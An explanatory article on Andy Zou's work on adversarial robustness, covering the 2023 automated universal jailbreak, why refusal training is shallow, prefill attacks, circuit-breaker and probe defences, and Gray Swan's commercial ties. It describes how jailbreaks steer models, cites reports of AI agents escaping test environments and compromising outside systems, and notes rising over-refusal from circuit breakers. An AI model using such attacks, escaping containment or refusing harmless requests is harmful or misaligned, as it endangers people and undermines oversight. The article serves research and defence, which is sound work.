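# Andy Zou's views on adversarial robustness as a central AI safety problem

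## Andy Zou and his case for adversarial robustness

Andy Zou is an AI safety researcher and a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He works mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and is best known for helping to show that people can make these models do what their developers trained them not to do. He studies adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail. Zou and his colleagues argue that current models have too little of it and that this matters more as companies give models real work to do. They look for part of the remedy in the numbers a model computes between reading an input and producing an answer.

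Andy Zou's homepage, *Andy Zou*, lists Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, both professors at Carnegie Mellon, as his doctoral advisers. The three founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells protection against them. MERL, Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory, describes Zou in its seminar notice *Red Teaming AI Agents in-the-wild* (2025) as Gray Swan's chief technology officer and a cofounder of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. His author page at the online magazine AI Frontiers, *Andy Zou*, gives the same title at Gray Swan.

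It is unclear whether he still holds that title. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists four company leaders, including Fredrikson as chief executive and Kolter as chief scientist, but not Zou. His absence from the list does not mean he has left. Gray Swan's catalogue of its own research, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, includes a March 2026 paper on which he is the seventh of many authors.

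### The basic terms

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and some of what it learns is harmful. Developers therefore add refusal training, which uses examples and human preferences to teach the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

Adversarial robustness is an older and broader idea than resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers first studied it in image recognition, where changing a few pixels in a picture of an orange, too slightly for a person to notice, can make a model report a banana. Robustness depends on how a model handles the worst input a motivated person can find, so a model can be reliable, almost never erring on the inputs people happen to send, and still have very little robustness.

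An AI agent is a model that takes actions with tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. Agents widen the problem because someone other than the user can try to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. Developers look for such weaknesses through red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail.

### The argument

The fullest general statement of Zou's case is *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, an essay he and Jason Hausenloy published in AI Frontiers in April 2025. It opens with a story about an AI system that runs the grid of the fictional Western Regional Power Authority. The system registers a surge in demand where none should exist, the surge overrides the safety limiters at a power station, and a transformer explodes. A county loses power, a hospital's emergency generators fail during surgery, and a packed commuter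 train stops in a tunnel. The lead engineer searches the logs for a cyberattack but finds no breach or malicious code. Months later, an audit reveals that attackers had steered the AI, which "had done exactly what it was told," with carefully written prompts.

Zou and Hausenloy's reasoning behind the story begins with people giving AI agents jobs that have consequences outside the conversation, such as in supply chains and energy grids. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which left more than 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours, hackers had to compromise the infrastructure itself. But an attacker who can steer a model through its ordinary inputs doesn't need to break into anything. Early jailbreaks took no technical skill, and presenting a forbidden request as a story or role-play was often enough.

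These two premises imply that the possible damage grows with what models can do and with what their owners connect them to. Zou made the same inference in *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), a short talk he gave alone, where he said the risks from agents are "increasing with capabilities because they're taking actions in the real world."

The second premise needs the most support, since developers have worked hard to make it false and, as Zou and Hausenloy grant, have made progress. On StrongREJECT, a collection of known jailbreak tactics, the original GPT-4 had a safety score of 37%, while OpenAI's later o1-mini and o3-mini reached 72 to 73%. Anthropic did better with Constitutional Classifiers, a system in which additional models screen the main model's inputs and outputs against a written list of harms. Anthropic reported that the system cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks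 from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, it opened the system to the public for a week-long challenge. After five days, four participants had passed all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak, which worked unchanged from question to question.

A remaining success rate of 4.4% is a problem because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.4% and fifty attempts, that chance is about 89%. This figure is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and an average over many prompts doesn't show how hard the best-guarded requests are to break. But it explains why security researchers are unimpressed by failure rates that would be acceptable in a spam filter.

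Zou and Hausenloy think that perfect robustness is out of reach and "might prove impossible." First, models often rely on extremely specific patterns in the training data, so an input can disrupt those patterns without changing anything a person would care about. Second, a model that blocks too much is useless, so its designers always have to give up some robustness or some usefulness. Neither reason is a proof, and the judgement rests largely on experience. By 2023, researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to stop similar attacks on image recognition without success, as Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times.

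The essay's recommendations are accordingly modest. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can stack several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses, and keep lowering the success rate of attacks. Zou and Hausenloy are much more pessimistic about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Zou sounded more optimistic by the end of 2025, when he closed his talk by calling himself "generally hopeful for resolving these problems," though he added that much work remained. The two positions are compatible if "resolving" means making attacks rare and difficult, which is probably what he meant.

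The grid story is explicitly hypothetical and is not evidence. It assumes that the operator has let an AI system control equipment where a mistake can kill, apparently with no independent device to stop it, and that attackers can send it prompts. An engineer could prevent that disaster by taking the authority away from the model, but the model would remain just as easy to fool. The argument therefore also needs the premise, which the essay leaves mostly unstated, that operators will give AI systems authority faster than they build limits around it.

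Developments since then support the premise about delegation but complicate the one about steering. "It's not chatbots anymore," Fredrikson told Fortune in October 2026; companies now deploy agents. In the same article, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the leading developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, when skilled red teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day. But in a June 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Fredrikson said that Gray Swan could still find ways to jailbreak or redirect the models that the leading developers brought to it. Kolter added that models have not traditionally become safer just by becoming bigger, and that developers have to train for safety explicitly. If that is right, models can become more capable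 without becoming more robust, which is the situation that Zou and Hausenloy worry about.

### Is robustness the central problem?

Zou and Hausenloy call the protection of AI systems "a societal imperative," but they do not rank it against the other problems that AI safety researchers study, so their argument does not show that robustness matters most. The idea that Zou regards robustness as central comes mostly from what he has worked on, and his own description of his priorities suggests a different emphasis.

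That description is a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which asked him why he cares about existential safety. In Future of Life Institute's *Andy Zou* he answers that AI systems may soon match or surpass people across a broad range of tasks, and that safety has to improve as quickly as capability. Asked for an example of his research, he names testbeds for tracking deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in agents. Only then does he write: "Separately, I also work on robustness, proxy gaming, and monitoring." (Proxy gaming is the pursuit of a measurable stand-in for a goal at the expense of the goal itself.)

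The statement has no date. The testbeds sound like MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Zou and his co-authors released in April 2023. It uses 134 text-based games to measure whether agents seek power, cause harm or break ethical rules in pursuit of reward. If he meant MACHIAVELLI, he probably wrote the statement before July 2023, when his jailbreak research made the news, and his priorities may have shifted afterwards.

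Zou's list of publications fits that reading. His homepage, where the latest news item is from July 2023, lists nine papers. One presents attacks on language models, and another, on image recognition, includes adversarial robustness as one of several safety measures. The other seven cover topics such as a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, forecasting world events, and agents that behave morally in text adventures. Zou concentrated on attacks and defences later, with the circuit breaker defence of 2024 and the agent competitions of 2025 and 2026.

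Some researchers also make a serious case for putting alignment first, meaning the work of giving a model the right aims. Adversarial robustness protects a model's intended behaviour against attackers, so it presupposes that the model behaves as intended when nobody is attacking it. A model that has acquired bad aims in training is dangerous even without an attacker, and making it harder to manipulate would not correct those aims.

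Events in 2026 gave them some support. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reports on the alarm that followed when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They write that several organisations had disclosed cases of their models escaping poorly sealed test environments and compromising outside organisations' systems. The letter does not mention anyone tricking the models into doing this.

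The incidents establish that serious harm can occur without an adversary, but not that the models had bad aims. The signatories say the incidents can be read as showing either the importance of alignment or careless security practice, and they ask for both better alignment and stronger containment. None of the letter's main recommendations, which include disconnecting dangerous models from the internet by default and reporting every containment failure, is about resistance to manipulation.

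A defender of Zou's emphasis could answer that good aims are of little use if a stranger's text can override them. Refusal training is one way developers try to give models acceptable aims, and jailbreaks show how shallow the result can be. This seems right, but it makes robustness only one of several necessary conditions for safety, without giving it priority over the others. The two programmes also share some tools. Representation engineering is a set of methods for reading and changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty or harm. Zou's work on it addressed truthfulness and power-seeking before he and his colleagues used it against jailbreaks.

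### The commercial interest

Zou's company, Gray Swan, also has money at stake. It sells an automated red-teaming agent called Shade and a monitoring product called Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while a system is running. It trains both products on attacks from Arena, its public platform where people compete for prizes by attacking models. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced in May that investors had put in $40 million. Link also counted 11 recent system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) that cite the company's evaluations. The announcement includes a direct sales pitch: "Every AI deployment is an open attack surface until proven otherwise."

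The companies whose models Gray Swan tests often pay for the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developer commissioned Gray Swan to attack the model with Shade, which made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the contest that Kahn describes. According to the contribution note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which Zou co-signed, Anthropic proposed the competition, Meta advised, and Gray Swan ran the competition and wrote the report. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee.

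These ties create competing incentives. A security company benefits when customers believe that the threat is grave, and benefits even more when they believe that its own products work. It also has reason not to embarrass the developers who hire it. The incentive to promote its own products deserves the most scrutiny in Zou's case, because the essay's main example of a defence that held up is two Gray Swan prototypes in a contest that Gray Swan ran. Zou and Hausenloy disclose that one of them cofounded the company. According to a note below the essay, the Center for AI Safety funds the magazine, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-authored the research behind the defence.

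The claim that models are easy to attack is better supported than the claim that a particular product protects them. According to Link, the founders researched such attacks before starting the company. A model's developer can also check a successful attack, whereas how strong a defence appears depends on how hard its testers have tried to break it.

### Whose words are whose

Almost everything in Zou's record is joint work, and much of the public comment on it comes from his colleagues. In the press coverage of July 2023, Metz named Zou as one of four authors of the jailbreak research, and the newspaper printed his photograph next to Kolter's, but the quotations from the team came from Kolter and Fredrikson. Perhaps the best-known remark about that research, "There is no obvious solution," is Kolter's. The statements in the Latent Space interview are not Zou's either, since he took no part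 in it.

Zou speaks only for himself in the Future of Life Institute statement and in his December 2025 talk, which appears to be his latest public statement without co-authors. Hausenloy shares equal credit for the essay. Zou's name on the research papers shows that he stood behind their findings, and his place in the author list roughly indicates his share of the work. He is first of four authors on the 2023 jailbreak paper and seventh of many on the 2026 competition paper.

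## The 2023 universal jailbreak and the weakness of refusal training

Until the summer of 2023, most jailbreaks were clever phrasings that people found by hand, and developers could patch each one once they heard of it. That July, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) how to generate jailbreaks automatically. Using small open-weight models, mainly Vicuna, they searched for text that made the model more likely to begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing. The same text also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not see.

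The team had not planned to attack commercial systems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had succeeded against Meta's open chatbot and were discussing the result when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. To their surprise, it worked. A later version of the paper adds Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind to the original four authors.

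### Results and reception

On Vicuna, the search produced successful attacks for 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. An attack counted as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, whether or not its instructions would have worked. These attacks used a separate text for each behaviour. To test whether one text could work universally, the team searched for a single text using 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Meta's Llama 2.

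For the commercial models, Zou and colleagues used 388 requests. The table shows the percentage with which each model complied.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short text | At least one of four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The best-known figures count an attack as successful if any of the four texts worked. The paper's introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, which is roughly right for GPT-3.5 but far too high for GPT-4, which another passage puts at 53.6%. The 66% for PaLM-2 isn't quite comparable with the rest, because the team checked eight replies to each request and needed only one to be harmful.

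The 2.1% for Claude 2 is about eight requests out of 388. In the paper's title, "universal" means that one text works across many requests, and "transferable" means that it works on other models. The title does not mean that one text worked on every chatbot. The text was close to universal on Vicuna but far from it on Claude 2.

Zou and colleagues doubted that the low figure showed much about Claude's alignment. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks tend to transfer better between a model and one trained on its answers. Claude's chat service also seemed to filter incoming text, and the team still got Claude 2 to comply in a few cases with some extra manual work. But if Vicuna's training explains the low figure for Claude 2, then the high figure for GPT-3.5 overstates how well such attacks transfer between unrelated models.

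The team told the companies about the jailbreak before publishing, and the companies replied that they were working on the problem. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that the direct harm from a chatbot producing toxic content "may not be especially severe," and that he was concerned about autonomous systems that attackers might hijack. Zou and Hausenloy made much the same argument in their essay two years later.

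### Why refusal is shallow

The 2023 attack targeted only the opening of the reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Once a reply begins by agreeing, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because people seldom write an agreement and then a refusal.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that acts on a model's internal representations. They first tested an ordinary refusal-trained model, Llama-3-8B, without this defence and found that its refusal training was easy to defeat. The model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests under normal conditions, but with 84.9% when the researchers supplied the first few words of its reply.

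The higher figure applies to attackers who can write the model's half of the conversation. Ordinary users typing into a chat window cannot do this, but people who run open-weight models on their own computers can, and in 2024 so could customers of Anthropic's API. The researchers also had a reason to want a weak baseline, since they were about to present a remedy, but another group got similar results.

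By October 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), from Princeton and Google DeepMind, had coined the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The term describes training that changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Zou made the argument in other terms in a talk that month, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (Zou, 2024). He described refusal as "an initial sort of classification" and said that once an attacker gets past it, the model's harmful states are so well connected that it goes on to give the entire answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* won an Outstanding Paper Award at a leading machine-learning conference in April 2025.

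Qi and colleagues first tested models that had received no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of their test requests, but only 2.1% when they started its reply with a short apology and refusal. They then compared the token-by-token predictions of base models and their safety-trained versions on harmful replies. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

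The arithmetic shows why training can stop there. Let *x* be a harmful request, *h* a harmful reply and *h*₁ the first token of that reply. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can push the product towards zero by shrinking only the first factor. An attacker who gets past the first token then faces something close to the original model. Ordinary training does little to correct this. Human demonstrators don't write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. A model trained on its own replies soon stops producing harmful openings, so it gets almost no training in recovering from them.

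Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama 2 on replies that begin harmfully and turn into refusals. When a harmful opening was supplied, the model's compliance fell from 42–57%, depending on the opening's length, to 3–5%. The success rate of the 2023 automated attack fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. Shallowness is probably a large part of why that attack works, but something else also contributes, since otherwise the training should have worked about as well against it as against supplied openings.

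The Princeton team and Zou's share no authors, but their work is not completely independent. According to Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, the Center for AI Safety, which Zou cofounded, provided part of the computing for the Princeton work.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the weakness persists, at least in open-weight models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that recent models from every family they tested still tended to continue a harmful reply that an attacker had started. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a new defence, takes it as established that current safety training is shallow.

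But how a developer trains refusal matters a lot. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three small open models in three ways. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34.3% of the prompts in a set of known jailbreaks after learning to imitate good answers, but with only 1.2% after learning from pairs of better and worse answers. On a larger and more varied set, the version trained on pairs still complied with 21.8%, and it wrongly refused 34.4% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. None of the three methods made refusal both widely spread through the model and easy to correct without reducing general ability.

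### What developers have improved

Commercial systems have become much harder to jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute compares two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours on the later one and had to invent a new attack. They have still found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

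The institute links the progress to extra layers of protection, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for discovered jailbreaks. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, argues that the progress comes from investment rather than greater intelligence. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports only a weak relationship between models' capability and their robustness in a competition run with Gray Swan (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation).

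The investment has also been selective. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get other harmful content. Davies admits that hours of expert effort are a rough measure, because they depend on who is attacking and what they already know. Still, a thirtyfold difference within the same model suggests that developers have guarded particular subjects well without fixing the underlying weakness.

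Zou acknowledged that same month that some recent models were making "incredible progress" on tests of agent security. But in June 2026, Fredrikson said that Gray Swan could still break the leading models, which suggests that the institute's broader finding remained true.

### The analogy with image recognition

Zou and colleagues based much of their pessimism on the long failure to stop similar attacks on image recognition. On a web page about the 2023 research, they wrote that the nature of deep learning might make such threats "inevitable." In his October 2025 Stanford slides, Zou reported that after a decade of work, a gap of more than 30 percentage points remained between accuracy on ordinary images (standard accuracy) and accuracy on images altered by an attacker (robust accuracy).

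Adversarial training was the most successful defence for image models, but it made them less accurate on ordinary pictures and protected them only against a narrow range of attacks. Similar problems have appeared in language models. The circuit breaker paper includes results for a version of the Mistral model adversarially trained against the 2023 attack. This version complied only 7.8% of the time under that attack, but 68.7% of the time under a different one. It also scored 6.00 on a test of conversational ability, against 7.60 for the ordinary version.

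The comparison is a weaker guide to whole products. An image classifier has to label every picture, whereas a chatbot can decline to answer. A chatbot also writes its reply in many steps, and Zou and colleagues argue in the circuit breaker paper that each step gives the defender another chance to interrupt. A company can screen the text with other models and ban persistent attackers. Tests of image classifiers usually allow none of this and often give the attacker full access to the model. But they usually limit the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice, while someone attacking a chatbot can write anything.

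So the analogy supports the prediction that perfect robustness will not arrive soon, as does the AI Security Institute's unbroken record of successful attacks. The analogy is much weaker evidence that defences will stop improving.

### From jailbreaks to alignment

In the title of their 2023 paper, Zou and his coauthors use "aligned" narrowly, which a footnote defines as trained not to produce harmful content. The paper tests only harmful content, but they "believe our results will likely apply to other alignment objectives." Those would include honesty and not seeking power, which matter far more to people worried about advanced AI than rude chatbot responses do.

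There is a reasonable argument for the extension. Developers use similar training methods to instil other traits. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture that any training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it will leave some prompt that brings the behaviour back. If the conjecture is true, it applies to dishonesty as well as to giving bomb-making instructions.

The evidence that refusal training is shallow, however, is a reason to doubt that honesty would fail in the same way. Refusal is unusual because the first few words of a response largely determine whether the model refuses, and those words are nearly always the same. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the safety-trained version of Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Dishonest answers have no standard opening, and a model can begin truthfully and mislead much later. There is therefore no obvious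 way to make a model dishonest by changing its first words, although a different attack might succeed.

A few months before the jailbreak paper, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that adversarial weakness poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals. This could happen when one model grades another during training. The model being trained is rewarded for anything that raises its grade, including answers that fool the grader, so training itself can produce attacks on the grader. The 2023 experiments do not test this argument either, but it links robustness to alignment more strongly than the footnote does, because it needs no malicious user and does not depend on refusal being shallow.

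## Circuit breakers: a defence that acts inside the model

Refusal training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply. Zou instead works on a model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023), published three months after the jailbreak paper, set out general methods for reading and changing these representations. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, calls the two steps "reading" and "control".

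To read a concept, researchers give the model pairs of inputs that differ mainly in that concept, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless one, and subtract the model's representation of one from its representation of the other. The direction in which these differences vary most becomes a "reading vector." Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find it. The dot product of this vector with the representation of a new input gives a score for the concept. To control the concept, researchers add or subtract the vector from the model's representations while it runs, or train the model so that the shift is permanent.

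In one of the paper's experiments, Zou and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. They built a reading vector for harmfulness in Vicuna from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The vector distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones more than 90% of the time, even when the researchers added a handwritten jailbreak or a text from the 2023 attack. So the harmfulness of a request could still be read inside Vicuna when a jailbreak changed what the model did.

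The researchers then amplified that internal signal. Vicuna's refusals of harmful requests rose from 65% to 84% under the handwritten jailbreak and from 16% to 83% under the automated one. The model also became somewhat less helpful. With no attack, it followed 88% of harmless instructions, down from 94%. The test covered only one small model and two attack texts, neither designed to disguise harmfulness inside the model.

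### The argument for circuit breakers

In June 2024, Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as an answer to "our attack from last July and the numerous jailbreaks that came after." Attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, so a defence that learns to recognise known attacks always lags behind new ones. The harmful replies that attackers want are much less varied. If a bomb recipe depends on roughly the same internal representations whichever trick elicited it, disrupting those representations blocks all the tricks, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

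Zou and colleagues also compare these defences in terms of safety engineering. Input filters reduce a system's exposure to attacks, and adversarial training removes particular vulnerabilities. Circuit breakers aim to remove the hazard itself, the model's ability to produce the harmful output.

The argument depends on the claim that a model represents harmful replies similarly, however an attacker obtains them. The Vicuna experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured representations of requests rather than replies.

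### How representation rerouting works

The paper's main technique, representation rerouting, trains a copy of the model and keeps the original unchanged for comparison. It needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful material written by a model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations that the model should handle as before, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B already refused many harmful requests, so the researchers added examples of proper refusals to keep training from erasing that behaviour.

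Refusal training created a difficulty because a model that refuses a harmful request never enters the internal state that the researchers wanted to disrupt. So they deleted the requests from some harmful examples and kept only the replies.

At each training step, both models process a batch from each set, and the researchers compute two losses (penalties that training tries to reduce). For harmful text, let *u* be the original model's representation and *v* the copy's. The rerouting loss is

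ReLU(cos(*u*, *v*)), where cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. For harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between the two models' representations.

Training concentrates at first on disrupting harmful representations and gives more weight to protecting harmless ones later. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*, where α is a constant. With α at 10, the value for Llama-3-8B, the weights are almost 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end.

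A two-dimensional example shows the effect, although real representations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose a harmful reply produces the vector (3, 4) in the original model. Before training, the copy produces the same vector, so the cosine is 25/25 = 1 and the loss is at its maximum. If training moves the copy's vector to (5, 0), the cosine falls to 15/25 = 0.6. At (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles and the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Moving the copy's vector to the exact opposite, (−3, −4), would not lower the loss any further, because ReLU turns the cosine of −1 into 0.

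Suppose that a harmless reply gives (1, 2) in the original and (1.3, 2.4) in the copy. The distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If the harmful vector is at (5, 0) halfway through training, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. Training lowers this total by turning the harmful vector further away and bringing the harmless one back toward (1, 2).

The procedure took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The finished model needs no more computation to run than the original. When it begins a harmful reply, its representations diverge from their usual path and it tends to produce nonsense or a refusal. In one test, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful reply, and the representations diverged sharply while the model was still reading that opening.

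### Results

Zou and colleagues tested the models with nine kinds of attack and with plain harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with. The average covers all ten conditions, and the last column is a score for conversational ability.

| Model | Plain request | 2023 automated attack | Opening of reply supplied | Average | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
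| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 12.4 | 44.5 | 84.9 | 38.1 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 8.00 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.21 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.8 | 88.7 | 95.0 | 76.7 | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training | 16.5 | 7.8 | 46.9 | 31.7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 4.9 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 7.53 |

The comparison on Mistral-7B is the best evidence for the argument. Circuit breakers did better than adversarial training in eight conditions, usually by a wide margin, although the researchers had not trained them against any particular attack. They also left the model's ability almost unchanged. Adversarial training did better against the attack used in that training, and slightly better against requests translated into other languages.

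Two-thirds of the original Llama-3-8B's 38.1% average comes from three attacks that require more than typing a message: supplying the start of the reply, altering the numerical form of the input, and editing the representations directly. Without those three, circuit breakers still reduce the average by a large amount, from 17.8% to 2.4%.

Cygnet, Gray Swan's version of Llama-3-8B, combines circuit breakers with other kinds of representation control, so its 0.8% can't be credited to circuit breakers alone. That figure comes entirely from the attack on the numerical input, which succeeded 7.9% of the time.

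The researchers also tried the method on a model that accepts images. It reduced the model's compliance from 91.0% to 14.3% when they altered images to provoke harmful replies. It does not solve the older problem of a classifier labelling an orange a banana, because circuit breakers interrupt harmful output and neither label is harmful.

To test agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. Circuit breakers reduced the model's compliance from 58% to 8%. When the researchers forced the model to begin its reply by calling a tool, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82% to 14%. They did not worsen the model's performance on ordinary tool use.

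In this test, the user made the harmful request, and the action was harmful in itself. In an indirect prompt injection, an action such as forwarding a file may be harmful only because a stranger's hidden instruction prompted it. A defence that looks for harmful content could easily miss such an attack.

### Reading without changing

The same paper tests a simpler defence called a harmfulness probe, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's representations as the model writes each token. If the probe flags any token, the system stops and substitutes a refusal.

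Across five conditions, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 32.6% with refusal training alone, 9.0% with the simplest probe, 6.8% with a slightly more complex one and 3.1% with representation rerouting. The researchers set the probes to refuse harmless requests about as often as the rerouted model did. Monitoring alone brought most of the benefit, but the comparison favours the probes because the attacks were not aimed at them, and Zou and colleagues warn that attackers can generally defeat probes.

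### Where the defence falls short

Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. The first limit matters a great deal, because defences such as circuit breakers generally fail against attacks that approach a harmful goal over several messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that safety-trained models often represented the harmful replies from these attacks as more benign than harmful, especially as the conversation grew longer, and offers this as a partial explanation. The finding is also direct evidence against the claim that a model represents harmful replies similarly however an attacker obtains them.

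Protection also depends on which harms are in the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted its own category well. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Defenders therefore still need to list the harms they want to prevent, though they don't need to list the attacks.

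Circuit breakers also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, which the circuit breaker paper compares favourably with 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus. When outside researchers tested harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5%. Claude 3 Opus refused only 9% of the same prompts.

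The two tests measure different things, because the outside test uses prompts close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and most real requests are nowhere near it. The result near the boundary is the one that matters for robustness, since making a model refuse more often is an easy way to make it harder to attack. Part of the fall in attack success probably comes from the model being stricter, not from it being better at telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The outside researchers still considered the method a major step forward.

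Later attacks adapted to circuit breakers have weakened such defences, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges.

### Filters that began to look inside

The main alternative to circuit breakers leaves the model unchanged and screens its inputs and outputs, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from its written list of harms, so it can cover a new kind of harm by revising the list and retraining the classifiers. In their AI Frontiers essay, Zou and Hausenloy treat the two approaches as complementary.

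The circuit breaker paper is more critical of filters, calling them cumbersome and resource-intensive. The first Constitutional Classifiers partly fit that description. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Because it checked inputs and outputs separately, it also missed attacks in which each half seemed harmless on its own.

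The later versions do read internal activations. In 2025, Anthropic found that simple probes on a model's own representations could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built such a probe into a full system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe screens all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which reads the request and reply together. The system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

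The combination worked better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. In about 1,700 hours of red teaming, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computing required. However, red teaming can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme had found none in the previous version either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

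This supports Zou's general view that a defence should use the model's internal representations. It supports circuit breakers less strongly, because Anthropic's probe reads those representations without rerouting them. Cunningham and colleagues cite both of Zou's papers as related work, but linear probes date back to at least 2016. The low running cost also weakens the objection that filters are too expensive.

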